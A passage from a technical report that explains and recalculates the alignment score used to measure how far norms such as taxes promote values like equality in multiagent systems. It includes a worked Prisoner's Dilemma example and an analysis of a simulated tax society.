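# Measuring how far a norm promotes a value: the alignment score of Sierra, Montes and colleagues

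## What the measure is and what it assumes

The alignment score measures how far a rule promotes a value. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC) devised it for multiagent systems, which are societies of many agents that act on their own, such as trading programs on an online marketplace or simulated taxpayers in a model economy. Whoever runs such a society can impose norms on it. In this literature, a norm is a rule that changes which actions the agents can take or what those actions lead to, such as a tax, a ban or a fine. A designer can use the score to judge whether a norm makes the society better by the standard of one named value, such as equality, and by how much.

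The alignment score is meant to help with the problem of value alignment, which is how to get artificial intelligence to respect human values. One approach is to build the values into each agent's reasoning. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that this requires complete access to the agents' inner workings, which the host of a platform lacks when other people have written the agents that use it. The host does control the rules, so Montes and Sierra treat alignment as a property of the norms and look for rules under which agents with their own aims still bring about good states of the world.

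### A world, a norm and a path

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) gave the original definition in *Value alignment*. They describe the world as a labelled transition system, a standard device in computer science, with a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $T$ of transitions. A state is a complete description of the modelled society at one moment. A transition $(s, a, s')$ means that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. When many agents act at the same time, $a$ can stand for the list of all their actions.

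A norm changes the transitions between states. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a person receives a salary. In a country without taxes, this action leads to a state in which she has the money she started with plus the full salary. In a country that taxes income at 20%, the same action from the same starting state adds only four fifths of the salary. The example doesn't specify a starting balance or salary, but if she starts with nothing and earns 1,000, she ends up with 1,000 in the first country and 800 in the second. A norm can also set the conditions under which an action is possible, and a ban removes transitions altogether.

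The result is a normative world, $(S_N, A, N, T_N)$, which has the same actions as before, the norms $N$ in force, and possibly new states and transitions. Montes and Sierra instead treat norms as a restriction that leaves a subset of the unregulated world's transitions. This suits their model society, where agents without rules may exchange money in any way they like, so every transfer a tax could cause is already possible. It fits the payday example less well, because the untaxed world there has no step from 0 to 800. The difference hardly matters for the score, since only the transitions that exist under the norm enter the calculation.

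A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. Three paydays make a path of three transitions, which runs through the states 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 without the tax and 0, 800, 1,600 and 2,400 with it. One person with one possible action has only one such path. But two agents with two options each can combine their actions in four ways at each step, which gives 1,048,576 different paths of ten steps (own calculation). Anyone who computes the score in practice therefore samples paths instead of listing them all.

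### The two formulas

To get from paths to a score, the value itself has to become a number. In the 2019 version this is the job of a preference function, $\mathsf{Prf}$. It takes two states and returns a number from −1 to 1 for how much an agent $\alpha$ prefers the second to the first by the standard of value $v$. Zero means that the agent is indifferent, and a negative number means that things have got worse. Sierra and colleagues then define the alignment of norm $n$ with value $v$ as

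$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p \in paths} \; \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)} \mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p \in paths} length(p)}$$

where $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states in which the $d$-th transition of path $p$ begins and ends. In words: take every path in the world with the norm in force, add up the preference changes over all the transitions of all those paths, and divide by the number of transitions. Suppose a norm leaves just two paths. One has two steps, with preference changes of 0.5 and 0.3; the other has three, with −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The changes sum to 0.8 over five transitions, so the score is 0.16 (own calculation). An average step under this norm improves the world slightly. A positive score means alignment and a negative one misalignment. Since the score averages changes from one step to the next, "step-change form" is a convenient name for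 it.

The superscript $\alpha$ indicates that the score, like the preferences behind it, belongs to a particular agent. Two people who understand equality differently can get different scores for the same tax without either being mistaken. Sierra and colleagues allow for pooling the preferences of a group, but leave the choice of method open. Both sums run only over the world with the norm, so a score of 0.16 describes how things go under the norm, which may not be caused by it. A rule that did nothing would score well in a society that was improving anyway. To compare two norms, one subtracts one score from the other, and the difference is called relative alignment.

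In the 2022 version a state function, $f_v$, takes the place of the preference function. It grades a single state from −1, where the state strongly opposes the value, through 0 for neutral, to 1, where the state strongly promotes it. Montes and Sierra also score a whole normative system $N$ at once, that is, a set of norms in force together with all their parameters, such as tax rates, fixed:

$$\mathsf{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v\left(out(P_N)\right)\right]$$

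Here $P_N$ is a random path under the normative system, $out$ gives its last state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over paths weighted by their probability. The score is therefore the average grade of the state in which the society ends up after running under the norms. This final-state form is a different quantity from the 2019 one, although both are called alignment and both range from −1 to 1.

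Sierra and colleagues presented their paper in 2019 at a workshop on responsible AI agents attached to AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. They didn't post it on the preprint server arXiv until October 2021, so the same paper circulates under both years. Nieves Montes and Sierra wrote a paper for a 2020 workshop, published as Montes and Sierra (2021), that adds concepts of equilibrium and optimality for values, modelled on the Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality in game theory. In their AAMAS 2021 paper, they moved from scoring norms to searching for them, and the 2022 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* extends that work.

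Giving each set of norms a score turns the search for the rules that best promote a value into a maximisation problem. The model society in the 2022 article has 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. Its four norms have twelve parameters in total: a tax rate for each of five wealth groups, each group's share of the redistributed fund, the probability of catching an evader, and the size of the fine. Montes and Sierra search for the settings that best serve equality with a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far.

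### What the score takes for granted

Both forms judge norms by their outcomes, which makes them consequentialist. For Sierra and colleagues, a value is a standard for judging which of two states of the world is better, and a norm promotes a value to the extent that it leads to states that rank higher by that standard. They draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values treats values as standards that refer to desirable goals and transcend specific actions. His theory fits the measure less closely than it appears to. In Montes and Sierra's summary of Schwartz, values can refer to behaviours as well as to goals and end states, but the function $f_v$ grades only states, so conduct counts only if it affects the state. Sierra and colleagues also concede in a footnote that consequentialism ultimately commits one to commensurable values, ones that can be measured against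 each other, even if it leaves open how to combine them.

An authority imposes norms as a means of encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, mostly through incentives. This definition excludes conventions, which spread through a population without anyone decreeing them. It also tends to assume that norms are enforced. Montes and Sierra accept perfectly enforceable norms and admit that these are not very representative of real life, though software can often guarantee compliance in a virtual environment. Where people can disobey, the model has to include disobedience, as theirs does with its ten evaders.

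The most important assumption is that someone has already defined the value in concrete terms, because the method cannot start from an abstract value. Equality may mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy, for example, but an even split of the chores between partners at home. Montes and Sierra leave this definition entirely to the system designer, and their agents do not learn it. If the designer's function captures equality badly, the calculation still returns a definite number, but that number measures something other than equality.

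Some recent work tries to relieve the designer of part of this. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to learn the function that gives a value its meaning and each agent's priorities among values, but it still starts from a predefined list of value labels. A function that was once right may also become outdated. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that members join and leave a society and that their values and norms evolve. They list systematic ways of detecting misalignment among the remaining challenges.

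### Judging the norm directly

The main alternative does not use paths. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses a function that directly assigns each norm a score for each value, from −1 if the norm totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it. At a border, for example, a norm that lets all passengers cross freely gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and a norm that obliges them to register their passports gets the reverse. The method then weights the values by how the society ranks them, and an optimisation program picks the best set of norms that neither conflict with nor duplicate one another.

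Sierra and colleagues object that this approach takes as given how much a norm supports a value, which is what needs to be modelled. Montes and Sierra go further and call the approach implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges the norm in itself. They object that it assigns numbers to this support without further justification, when the support should be established from the norm's outcomes.

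The payday example gives the objection some force. Someone asked to rate a 20% income tax for equality might well give it a positive score. In the taxed world, salaries of 1,000 and 2,000 become 800 and 1,600, so the poorer person still has half of what the richer one has (own calculation). The tax has done nothing for equality if equality depends on the ratio between salaries, but it has helped if equality depends on the absolute gap, which has shrunk from 1,000 to 800. Working out the tax's consequences corrects a hasty judgement about the tax, but only after someone has judged what counts as equality in a state. Both approaches therefore rest on human judgement, but a single judgement about states can be used to assess every proposed tax, including taxes whose effects nobody has guessed.

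Simulation needs a simulator, though, and most real rules don't have one. By November 2017, consultations on Parlement et Citoyens, a website through which French citizens take part in lawmaking, had produced 1,411 proposed articles. It is hard to imagine anyone building a credible model of French society under each of them. Serramia and colleagues offer their method for such cases. With 5,000 candidate norms and randomly assigned values, the median run took 227 seconds on a desktop processor. Some values are also hard to assess by outcomes. It isn't obvious, for example, which later state of the world is better because mourners wore black. One could record their clothes in the state and have $f_v$ reward dark ones, but that would repeat the direct judgement in a more complicated form.

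The weakness of the direct approach is the source of its numbers. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), themselves proponents of the approach, concede in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* that degrees of promotion are hard to ascertain and that turning qualitative information into numbers invites errors and biases. They ask the decision-maker only whether a norm promotes a value, which is easier to answer honestly but doesn't measure how much the norm promotes it. They also require that two mutually exclusive norms never promote the same value. A 20% tax and a 30% tax on the same income are mutually exclusive, so at most one of them could count as promoting equality, and the method can't be used to compare how much each promotes it.

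*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) again uses numbers, but derives them for norms from judgements about actions. For each value, one number says how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and another how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two, and a prohibition by the same amount with the sign reversed. In their example, cleaning up garbage that blocks the way rates 0.8 for civility and skipping it rates 0, so an obligation to clean promotes civility by 0.4. Serramia and colleagues describe their approach as inherently utilitarian, although Montes and Sierra had called its forerunner deontological. The deontological label fits the inputs, which are verdicts on kinds of action, and the utilitarian label fits the selection step,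 which maximises a sum.

Serramia and colleagues observe that researchers often use functions for how far norms promote values but typically neglect to formalise them mathematically, and they cite the 2019 proposal by Sierra and colleagues as an exception. The proposed formula averages over every transition in the world with the norm in force, whether or not the norm affected it, so their summary of the measure as the increase in preference over the transitions the norm affects is not quite accurate. If paydays make up one step in a hundred and the other steps are unchanged, even the largest possible effect of an income tax on each payday, from −1 to 1, raises the score by only 0.02 (own calculation).

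## A complete calculation: taxes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the score by comparing three tax rules in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The example is small enough to calculate exactly, which is worth doing because several of their rankings don't follow from their definitions.

### The game and its taxes

Two players, α and β, simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does (9 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 0), but both gain more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

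The players, α and β, play ten rounds. A state is the pair $(x, y)$ of their accumulated gains, each round is a transition, and the ten rounds form a path. In Sierra and colleagues' version, each player picks at random from a permitted set of actions, which contains cooperation, defection or both. The textbook version instead assumes that both players rationally pursue their own interest.

There are three norms. Under $n_0$ nobody pays tax. The incremental tax, $n_1$, takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The fixed tax, $n_2$, takes a third of every gain. The players therefore keep the following amounts, with α's first:

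| Round | No tax ($n_0$) | Incremental tax ($n_1$) | One-third tax ($n_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The state includes only what the players keep, and nobody redistributes the tax revenue, so a tax can reduce inequality only by shrinking large gains more than small ones. The incremental tax does this, but it also makes mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection. That would matter a great deal if the players responded to incentives, but they act at random, so the example leaves out any effect of the taxes on behaviour.

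### Four readings of equality

Sierra and colleagues define four preference functions for equality, numbered 7 to 10 in their paper. Each scores the step from a state $(x, y)$ to the next state $(x', y')$ from α's point of view.

Equation 7 is for someone who cares only about equality:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

Each fraction is the difference between the players' wealth divided by the richer player's wealth. This measure of inequality is 0 when they have the same amount and 1 when one of them has nothing. The preference is the fall in inequality over the step.

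Equation 8 is meant for someone who prefers more equal states only if her own gain is not lower:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \left(1 - \frac{|y'-x'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}\right) \cdot \frac{x'-x}{\max\{x',x\}}$$

Equation 9 is meant for someone who prefers a higher personal gain only if equality is not lower:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{x'-x}{2\max\{x',x\}} - \frac{y'-y}{2\max\{y',y\}}$$

Equation 10 is for someone who wants personal gain regardless of equality:

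$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{x'-x}{\max\{x',x\}}$$

The differences are easiest to see in a single round. Suppose that both players have 6 and nobody pays tax. The four possible outcomes of the next round then get these grades (own calculation):

| Next round | New state | Eq. 7 | Eq. 8 | Eq. 9 | Eq. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (12, 12) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| α cooperates, β defects | (6, 15) | −0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
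| α defects, β cooperates | (15, 6) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both defect | (9, 9) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The third line shows that two of the formulas don't match their descriptions. When α defects against a cooperator, the players go from perfect equality to β having less than half as much as α. Someone who wants personal gain only if equality does not fall should not welcome this step, but Equation 9 gives it a grade of 0.30. The formula instead measures whether α's wealth grows proportionally faster than β's. Equation 8 also gives the step a positive grade, because it multiplies α's growth by the equality of the new state, regardless of whether equality has risen or fallen.

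Equations 8 and 10 are also odd in that they can never be negative in this game. Wealth never falls, so $x' - x$ is always zero or more, and so is everything that multiplies it. Under these two functions, no tax on gains could count as misaligned, even one of 99%.

### One score, worked out by hand

In the first case that Sierra and colleagues report, α always cooperates, β picks either action with equal probability, and the preferences come from Equation 7. They estimate each score from 20,000 sampled paths of ten rounds. Only β's choices vary, so there are just 1,024 different paths, and listing them all takes less work than sampling.

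A path of three rounds illustrates the procedure. Suppose β defects once and then cooperates twice. Without tax, the players go from (0, 0) to (0, 9), (6, 15) and (12, 21). Inequality is 1 after the first round, 0.6 after the second and 0.429 after the third, so the three preferences are −1, 0.4 and 0.171. They sum to −0.429, or −0.143 per step. Under the incremental tax, the same choices take the players to (0, 4), (3, 7) and (6, 10). The preferences are then −1, 0.429 and 0.171, which sum to −0.4, or −0.133 per step (own calculation).

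In both cases the sum is simply the final inequality with a minus sign, because each intermediate inequality enters once with a plus and once with a minus. For ten rounds it is therefore enough to know where each path ends, and that depends only on how many times β defects. Call this number $m$. Without tax, α ends with $6(10-m)$ and β with $60+3m$, so the gap is $9m$. Under the incremental tax, α ends with $3(10-m)$ and β with $30+m$, and the gap is $4m$. The final inequalities are

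$$I_0(m) = \frac{9m}{60+3m} = \frac{3m}{20+m}, \qquad I_1(m) = \frac{4m}{30+m}.$$

With five defections, the most common number, α has 30 and β has 75 without tax, an inequality of 0.6. The incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, an inequality of 0.571. It takes half of α's gains and slightly more than half of β's, so most of the money it removes does not reduce inequality.

To average over all paths, each $m$ gets a weight equal to the share of the 1,024 sequences that contain $m$ defections. No defections occur in one sequence, for example, and five in 252. The average final inequality is 0.590 without tax and 0.564 with the incremental tax. Dividing by the ten steps and restoring the minus sign gives the scores:

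$$\mathsf{Algn}_{n_0} = -0.0590, \qquad \mathsf{Algn}_{n_1} = -0.0564$$

The relative alignment of the incremental tax against no tax is therefore 0.0026 (own calculation). This value is small partly because the set-up uses very little of the scale from −1 to 1. Final inequality lies between 0 and 1, so every score after ten rounds from an equal start must lie between −0.1 and 0. Despite the small gap, the incremental tax gives the more equal result in 1,022 of the 1,024 sequences. The two norms tie in the other two, in which β always cooperates or always defects.

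The better norm still scores below zero, so by the usual reading it is misaligned with equality. The score is negative because both players start with zero wealth, and no norm can make them more equal than they already are. If one player had held all the wealth at the start, inequality would have begun at 1, its maximum, and no norm could have scored below zero.

This calculation needs two assumptions that Sierra and colleagues leave unstated. One is the starting state. They describe a state by accumulated gains, which suggests a start at (0, 0). Montes and Sierra (2020) explicitly start there for the same game and payoffs in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*. They call this starting state a "very peculiar position of perfect equality" and give it as a reason to grade the disparity in each state reached instead of the change between consecutive states. Their new function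 for personal gain can also be negative, since it gives −1 to a round in which the player earns nothing.

The other assumption concerns division by zero. At (0, 0), the first fraction in Equation 7 is 0/0, which is undefined, and the natural choice is to count it as zero inequality. Equations 8 to 10 have the same problem for as long as a player has earned nothing, and the natural choice there is to count the growth as zero. None of the taxes turns a positive gain into zero or the reverse, so the undefined fractions appear in the same places under every norm, and no fixed convention can change a ranking here (own derivation).

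### Why most of the norms must tie

The one-third tax multiplies every gain by two thirds. Because the players start from zero, it also multiplies every accumulated total by two thirds. All four equations are built from ratios of these totals, so the two thirds cancel. For example, a final state of (30, 75) without tax becomes (20, 50) with it, and the inequality is 0.6 in both. The one-third tax must therefore give exactly the same result as no tax on every path, for all four readings of equality. The same would hold for any flat tax below 100%.

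This is reasonable for Equation 7 and matches the payday example, in which a flat tax left the ratio between two salaries unchanged. It is much stranger for Equation 10, which is supposed to represent pure self-interest, because a selfish player should mind losing a third of her income. The loss doesn't affect the result of Equation 10 because the equation measures the latest gain as a share of everything accumulated so far, and the tax has reduced both in the same proportion.

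Equation 10 in fact gives the same score to all three norms in every case that Sierra and colleagues consider. Take a player who always earns something. After round $k$ she has collected $k$ gains, all drawn at random in the same way, so on average the latest one makes up $1/k$ of her total. Averaged over ten rounds, her score is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) = 0.293,$$

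whatever the size of the gains. If some rounds pay her nothing, the score is lower, but by an amount that depends only on how often this happens, and the taxes don't affect that. Equation 9 is half the difference between two such terms, one for each player, so its score is also the same under every norm (own derivation). As long as the players choose at random, these two readings cannot distinguish between the three taxes at all.

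Only Equations 7 and 8 still distinguish the norms, and the incremental tax does better under both in every case. This tax makes a lone defector's payoff smaller relative to what the players earn when they make the same choice, so their totals stay closer together.

### The printed rankings against the definitions

Sierra and colleagues report 17 cases, which combine the four equations with different sets of actions. The table below compares their rankings with scores recalculated for this report from the definitions. The scores are exact to the digits shown, except in row 17, which is an estimate. C stands for always cooperating, D for always defecting and "either" for a random choice; ≻ means "better aligned than" and ∼ means a tie. No tax and the one-third tax share a column because their scores are identical.

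| Row | α / β | Eq. | $n_0$, $n_2$ | $n_1$ | Printed ranking | Recalculated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C / either | 7 | −0.0590 | −0.0564 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | same |
| 5 | D / either | 7 | −0.0730 | −0.0564 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | same |
| 9 | either / C | 7 | −0.0590 | −0.0564 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | same |
| 13 | either / D | 7 | −0.0730 | −0.0564 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | same |
| 2 | C / either | 8 | 0.1326 | 0.1366 | all tie | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ |
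| 6 | D / either | 8 | 0.1112 | 0.1366 | all tie | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ |
| 10 | either / C | 8 | 0.1326 | 0.1366 | all tie | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ |
| 14 | either / D | 8 | 0.1112 | 0.1366 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | same |
| 3 | C / either | 9 | −0.0347 | −0.0347 | all tie | same |
| 7 | D / either | 9 | 0.0347 | 0.0347 | all tie | same |
| 11 | either / C | 9 | 0.0347 | 0.0347 | all tie | same |
| 15 | either / D | 9 | −0.0347 | −0.0347 | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ | all tie |
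| 4 | C / either | 10 | 0.2236 | 0.2236 | $n_0 ≻ n_2 ≻ n_1$ | all tie |
| 8 | D / either | 10 | 0.2929 | 0.2929 | misprinted | all tie |
| 12 | either / C | 10 | 0.2929 | 0.2929 | all tie | same |
| 16 | either / D | 10 | 0.2236 | 0.2236 | $n_0 ∼ n_1 ≻ n_2$ | all tie |
| 17 | either / either | 7 | −0.028 | −0.023 | all tie | $n_1 ≻ n_0 ∼ n_2$ |

Nine of the 17 printed rankings follow from the definitions, including all four where Equation 7 applies and only one player varies. Row 8 can't be checked because the paper prints both a tie sign and a "better than" sign between $n_1$ and $n_2$.

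Rows 4 and 16 are the plainest errors, because there the norms tie on every path, not just on average. In row 4, α always cooperates, so each round she gets either nothing or a fixed amount: 6 without tax, 3 under the incremental tax, and 4 under the one-third tax. The norms differ only in scale, which doesn't affect the result of Equation 10. In row 16, β always defects, so α gets 0 or 3 both without tax and under the incremental tax. The one-third tax turns the 3 into a 2, which again changes only the scale. The formula doesn't produce the order printed in row 4, though one would expect that order from a selfish player who likes to keep her money.

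Rows 6 and 14 contradict each other. In both, one player always defects and the other chooses at random, and the rows differ only in which player is α. Equation 8 treats the two situations alike on average, so the scores are the same in both rows, but row 6 shows a tie and row 14 puts the incremental tax ahead. The incremental tax scores 0.0254 higher, about ten times the gap that counts as a strict ranking in row 1, so row 6 is wrong.

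A tolerance for small differences could explain some of the other ties. Sierra and colleagues must have used one, because two independently sampled estimates almost never agree to the last digit, but they don't say how large it was. No fixed threshold fits, since rows 2 and 10 are reported as ties with a gap of 0.0040, while row 1 has a strict ranking with a gap of 0.0026. A threshold relative to the size of the scores would fit better. The gap is 3.0% of the untaxed score in rows 2 and 10 and 4.4% in row 1, so a 4% cut-off would reproduce all three results. It would not reproduce row 6, where the gap is 23%, or row 17 (own calculation).

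Row 17, where both players choose at random, shows a tie for every equation. That is right for Equations 9 and 10, but the incremental tax is ahead by about 0.0045 per step under Equation 7 and by about 0.01 under Equation 8 (own estimates). Sierra and colleagues attribute the tie to random play on both sides leading to an egalitarian society, in which no norm increases inequality. But the players are equal only in their expected earnings. In any one run, one of them usually gets luckier, and without tax they finish with exactly equal wealth in only about 18% of runs. On average, the final gap is about 28% of the richer player's wealth without tax and about 23% under the incremental tax (own estimates). The score averages the inequality of each path, so these gaps affect it even though the players' expected earnings are equal.

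These discrepancies affect some of Sierra and colleagues' conclusions. The recalculation confirms their finding that the incremental tax is best for a strong supporter of equality whatever the players do, and extends it to row 17. They also find that moderate supporters, represented by Equations 8 and 9, have no favourite norm unless β always defects and so ends up richer, in which case they prefer the incremental tax. But by the definitions, supporters represented by Equation 8 prefer the incremental tax whichever player is richer, and those represented by Equation 9 never have a favourite.

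The errors may have arisen because the simulations started from some positive wealth instead of zero. This is conjecture, but it fits several rows. With a positive start, taking a third of every gain would no longer just scale α's wealth, because the initial wealth goes untaxed. A smaller gain would then increase α's total by a smaller proportion, which would lower the result of Equation 10. In row 4, where the gains are 6, 4 and 3, the order would be no tax, the one-third tax and the incremental tax, as printed. In row 16, where they are 3, 3 and 2, no tax and the incremental tax would tie ahead of the one-third tax, also as printed. A positive start would also put the incremental tax ahead of no tax in row 15.

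Row 12 doesn't fit, however. There β always cooperates, and α gains 6 or 9 per round without tax, or 4 or 6 under the one-third tax. If starting wealth is positive, having no tax should score higher than the one-third tax on every path, but the printed result is a tie (own derivation). A generous tolerance might explain the tie if starting wealth were small, but it should then also produce a tie in row 4, where the difference is similar and the printed ranking is strict. The paper gives only the order of the norms, not their scores, so we can't tell which calculation produced the printed results.

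## Expressing one or several values as numbers

Anyone who computes an alignment score first has to turn the value into a function. The result depends heavily on which function they choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the incremental tax scores higher under two of the four readings of equality, while the taxes score the same under the other two. The 2019 and 2022 papers require different kinds of function, and neither gives a general method for finding one.

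### Preferences and state functions

Sierra and colleagues start from the properties of a state. Each value $v$ has a set $\Phi_v$ of relevant properties. For equality between men and women, the set might contain equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not the property that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The preference between two states depends only on how far each of them satisfies the set:

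$$\mathsf{Prf}_v(s,s') = h\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\, P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big)$$

Here $P(s \models \Phi_v)$ is the probability that state $s$ satisfies the properties, and $h$ is a function that turns the two probabilities into a number from −1 to 1. Sierra and colleagues leave both $P$ and $h$ to future work. The simplest $h$ is the second probability minus the first, and Equation 7 has this form if one minus inequality replaces the probability.

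The meaning of $P$ is less clear, because Sierra and colleagues describe it both as a probability and as a degree of satisfaction. Suppose a country introduces equal pay but keeps unequal parental leave. It certainly doesn't have both properties, so the probability that it satisfies the set is still 0. But it now has one of the two, so the degree of satisfaction could be 0.5. With the simple difference for $h$, the preference for the reform is 0 if $P$ is a probability and 0.5 if it is a degree (own calculation). If $P$ is a probability, equal pay therefore adds nothing to the measured equality until the country also introduces equal leave.

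Montes and Sierra instead ask the designer for a state function, which grades single states. Any state function can be turned into a preference function by subtracting the old state's grade from the new one's and halving the result, which keeps it between −1 and 1. But not every preference function can be derived from a state function. For example, someone might prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each by 0.5. No set of grades can reproduce these circular preferences, because A would need a higher grade than itself.

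The designer has to write the function in terms of what the model records about its states, so a function written for one model will not usually work for another.

### The tax model and its two functions

Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on their model society of 200 agents. Each agent starts with random wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). A state lists every agent's wealth and group. Ten agents, the evaders, try to skip their taxes at every step, and the other 190 always pay. No agent changes its behaviour in response to the rules.

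Under the four norms, agents pay a share of their current wealth, not their income, into a common fund at each step. The fund then grows by 5% and goes back to the five groups in shares that add up to 100%. The members of a group, including evaders, split their group's share equally. The detection rate can't exceed 50%, because real tax authorities struggle to catch evaders. An evader who gets caught pays the tax she owed plus the fine, up to her total wealth.

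The designer wants to promote equality and fairness. For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of economic inequality:

$$GI(s) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2\,n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the wealth of agent $i$, $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ is their average wealth. In words, it is the average gap between two agents divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent in a large society has everything. To turn it into a grade that runs in the right direction, they set

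$$f_{eq}(s) = 1 - 2\,GI(s).$$

A Gini index of 0 gives 1, and an index of 1 gives −1. An index of 0.5 counts as neutral only because it lies in the middle of the scale. A designer who thinks 0.3 is already unjust would need a different function.

The meaning of a grade also depends on the size of the society. If one of two agents has everything, the Gini index is only 0.5, so $f_{eq}$ is 0 and the most unequal state possible counts as neutral. If one of 200 agents has everything, the index is 0.995 and the grade is −0.99 (own calculation).

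Fairness here means that evaders should suffer for evading. The function takes the share of evaders who are in the poorest group and rescales it:

$$f_{fair}(s) = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{evaders in group 1}}{\text{all evaders}} - 1$$

With ten evaders, each one in the poorest group adds 0.2 to the grade. The grade is −1 if none are in that group, 0 if five are and 1 if all ten are. If the evaders were scattered at random, about two would be in the poorest group, giving a grade of about −0.6. The grade can reach 1 only if that group has room for every evader. It holds 40 people, so with 50 evaders the grade could not exceed 0.6 (own calculation). Montes and Sierra note that the function would have to change in such a case.

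### What the functions leave out

The Gini index depends on the amounts people have, but not on who has them. If an evader and an honest agent swapped fortunes, the index would stay the same. The fairness function depends only on which group the evaders are in, not on how the honest agents are doing. A search for the best rules can exploit both gaps.

The table below shows the tax rates and shares of the fund that Montes and Sierra's search found for each value. It also shows the average wealth of honest agents in each group before and after the first step, calculated for this report without the evaders' effect on the fund.

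| Group | Wealth at start | Best for equality: tax / share of fund | Wealth after one step | Best for fairness: tax / share of fund | Wealth after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poorest) | 10 | 20% / 20% | 23 | 1% / 2% | 13 |
| 2 | 30 | 29% / 22% | 38 | 30% / 23% | 54 |
| 3 | 50 | 26% / 19% | 51 | 37% / 42% | 92 |
| 4 | 70 | 35% / 26% | 65 | 72% / 24% | 54 |
| 5 (richest) | 90 | 27% / 13% | 76 | 66% / 9% | 44 |

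The equality rules shrink the gap between the richest and poorest groups of honest agents from 80 to about 52 in a single step. But an evader in the richest group who doesn't get caught keeps her 90 and receives another 10 from the fund, so she has 100 while the honest members of her group have 76. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders end up as the richest people in the society.

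This hardly affects the equality score, because there are so few evaders. If 190 honest agents had 100 each and ten evaders had 200 each, $f_{eq}$ would still be 0.91 (own calculation).

The fairness rules push evaders to the bottom of the wealth distribution, but they also hurt law-abiding agents. Those in the richest group lose half their wealth in one step, and those in the poorest group gain almost nothing. Montes and Sierra report that the rules impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the original wealth range.

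They explain that the rules take wealth from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, and send it to the middle, where most people are honest. This can't be the whole mechanism, because evaders pay the tax only when they are caught. The high tax rates matter because an evader caught in the richest group loses everything she has to the 66% tax and the fine. She is left with her share of the fund, about 13, which puts her in the poorest group. That group receives only 2% of the fund, so she has little chance of climbing out (own calculation). The detection rate and the fine are almost the same as under the equality rules (45% and 56%, against 44% and 61%), but those rules tax the richest group at only 27%, so a caught evader keeps some of her wealth.

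A society can get a perfect fairness grade with results that few people would call fair. The poorest group always has 40 members, so when all ten evaders are in it, 30 honest agents are too. The function also depends only on rank, so if all ten evaders had 99.99 and everyone else had 100, the evaders would count as fully punished. Fairness would then be exactly 1 and equality almost 1.

A designer who sees such results can change the functions and search again, as Montes and Sierra recommend. For instance, the designer could grade fairness by the gap between evaders and honest agents with the same starting wealth. This would deal with the 99.99 case, but the designer would have to decide how large a gap is fair.

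### Combining people and values

Most societies contain several people who care about several values. Sierra and colleagues describe four ways of aggregating their preferences. One combines a person's preferences over all values into an overall preference for that person. Another combines everyone's preferences for a single value into a group preference for that value. The other two produce a preference for the whole group over all values, either by combining the people's overall preferences or by combining the group's preferences for each value.

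If every step is a plain average, the route makes no difference. For a group $G$ and a set of values $V$,

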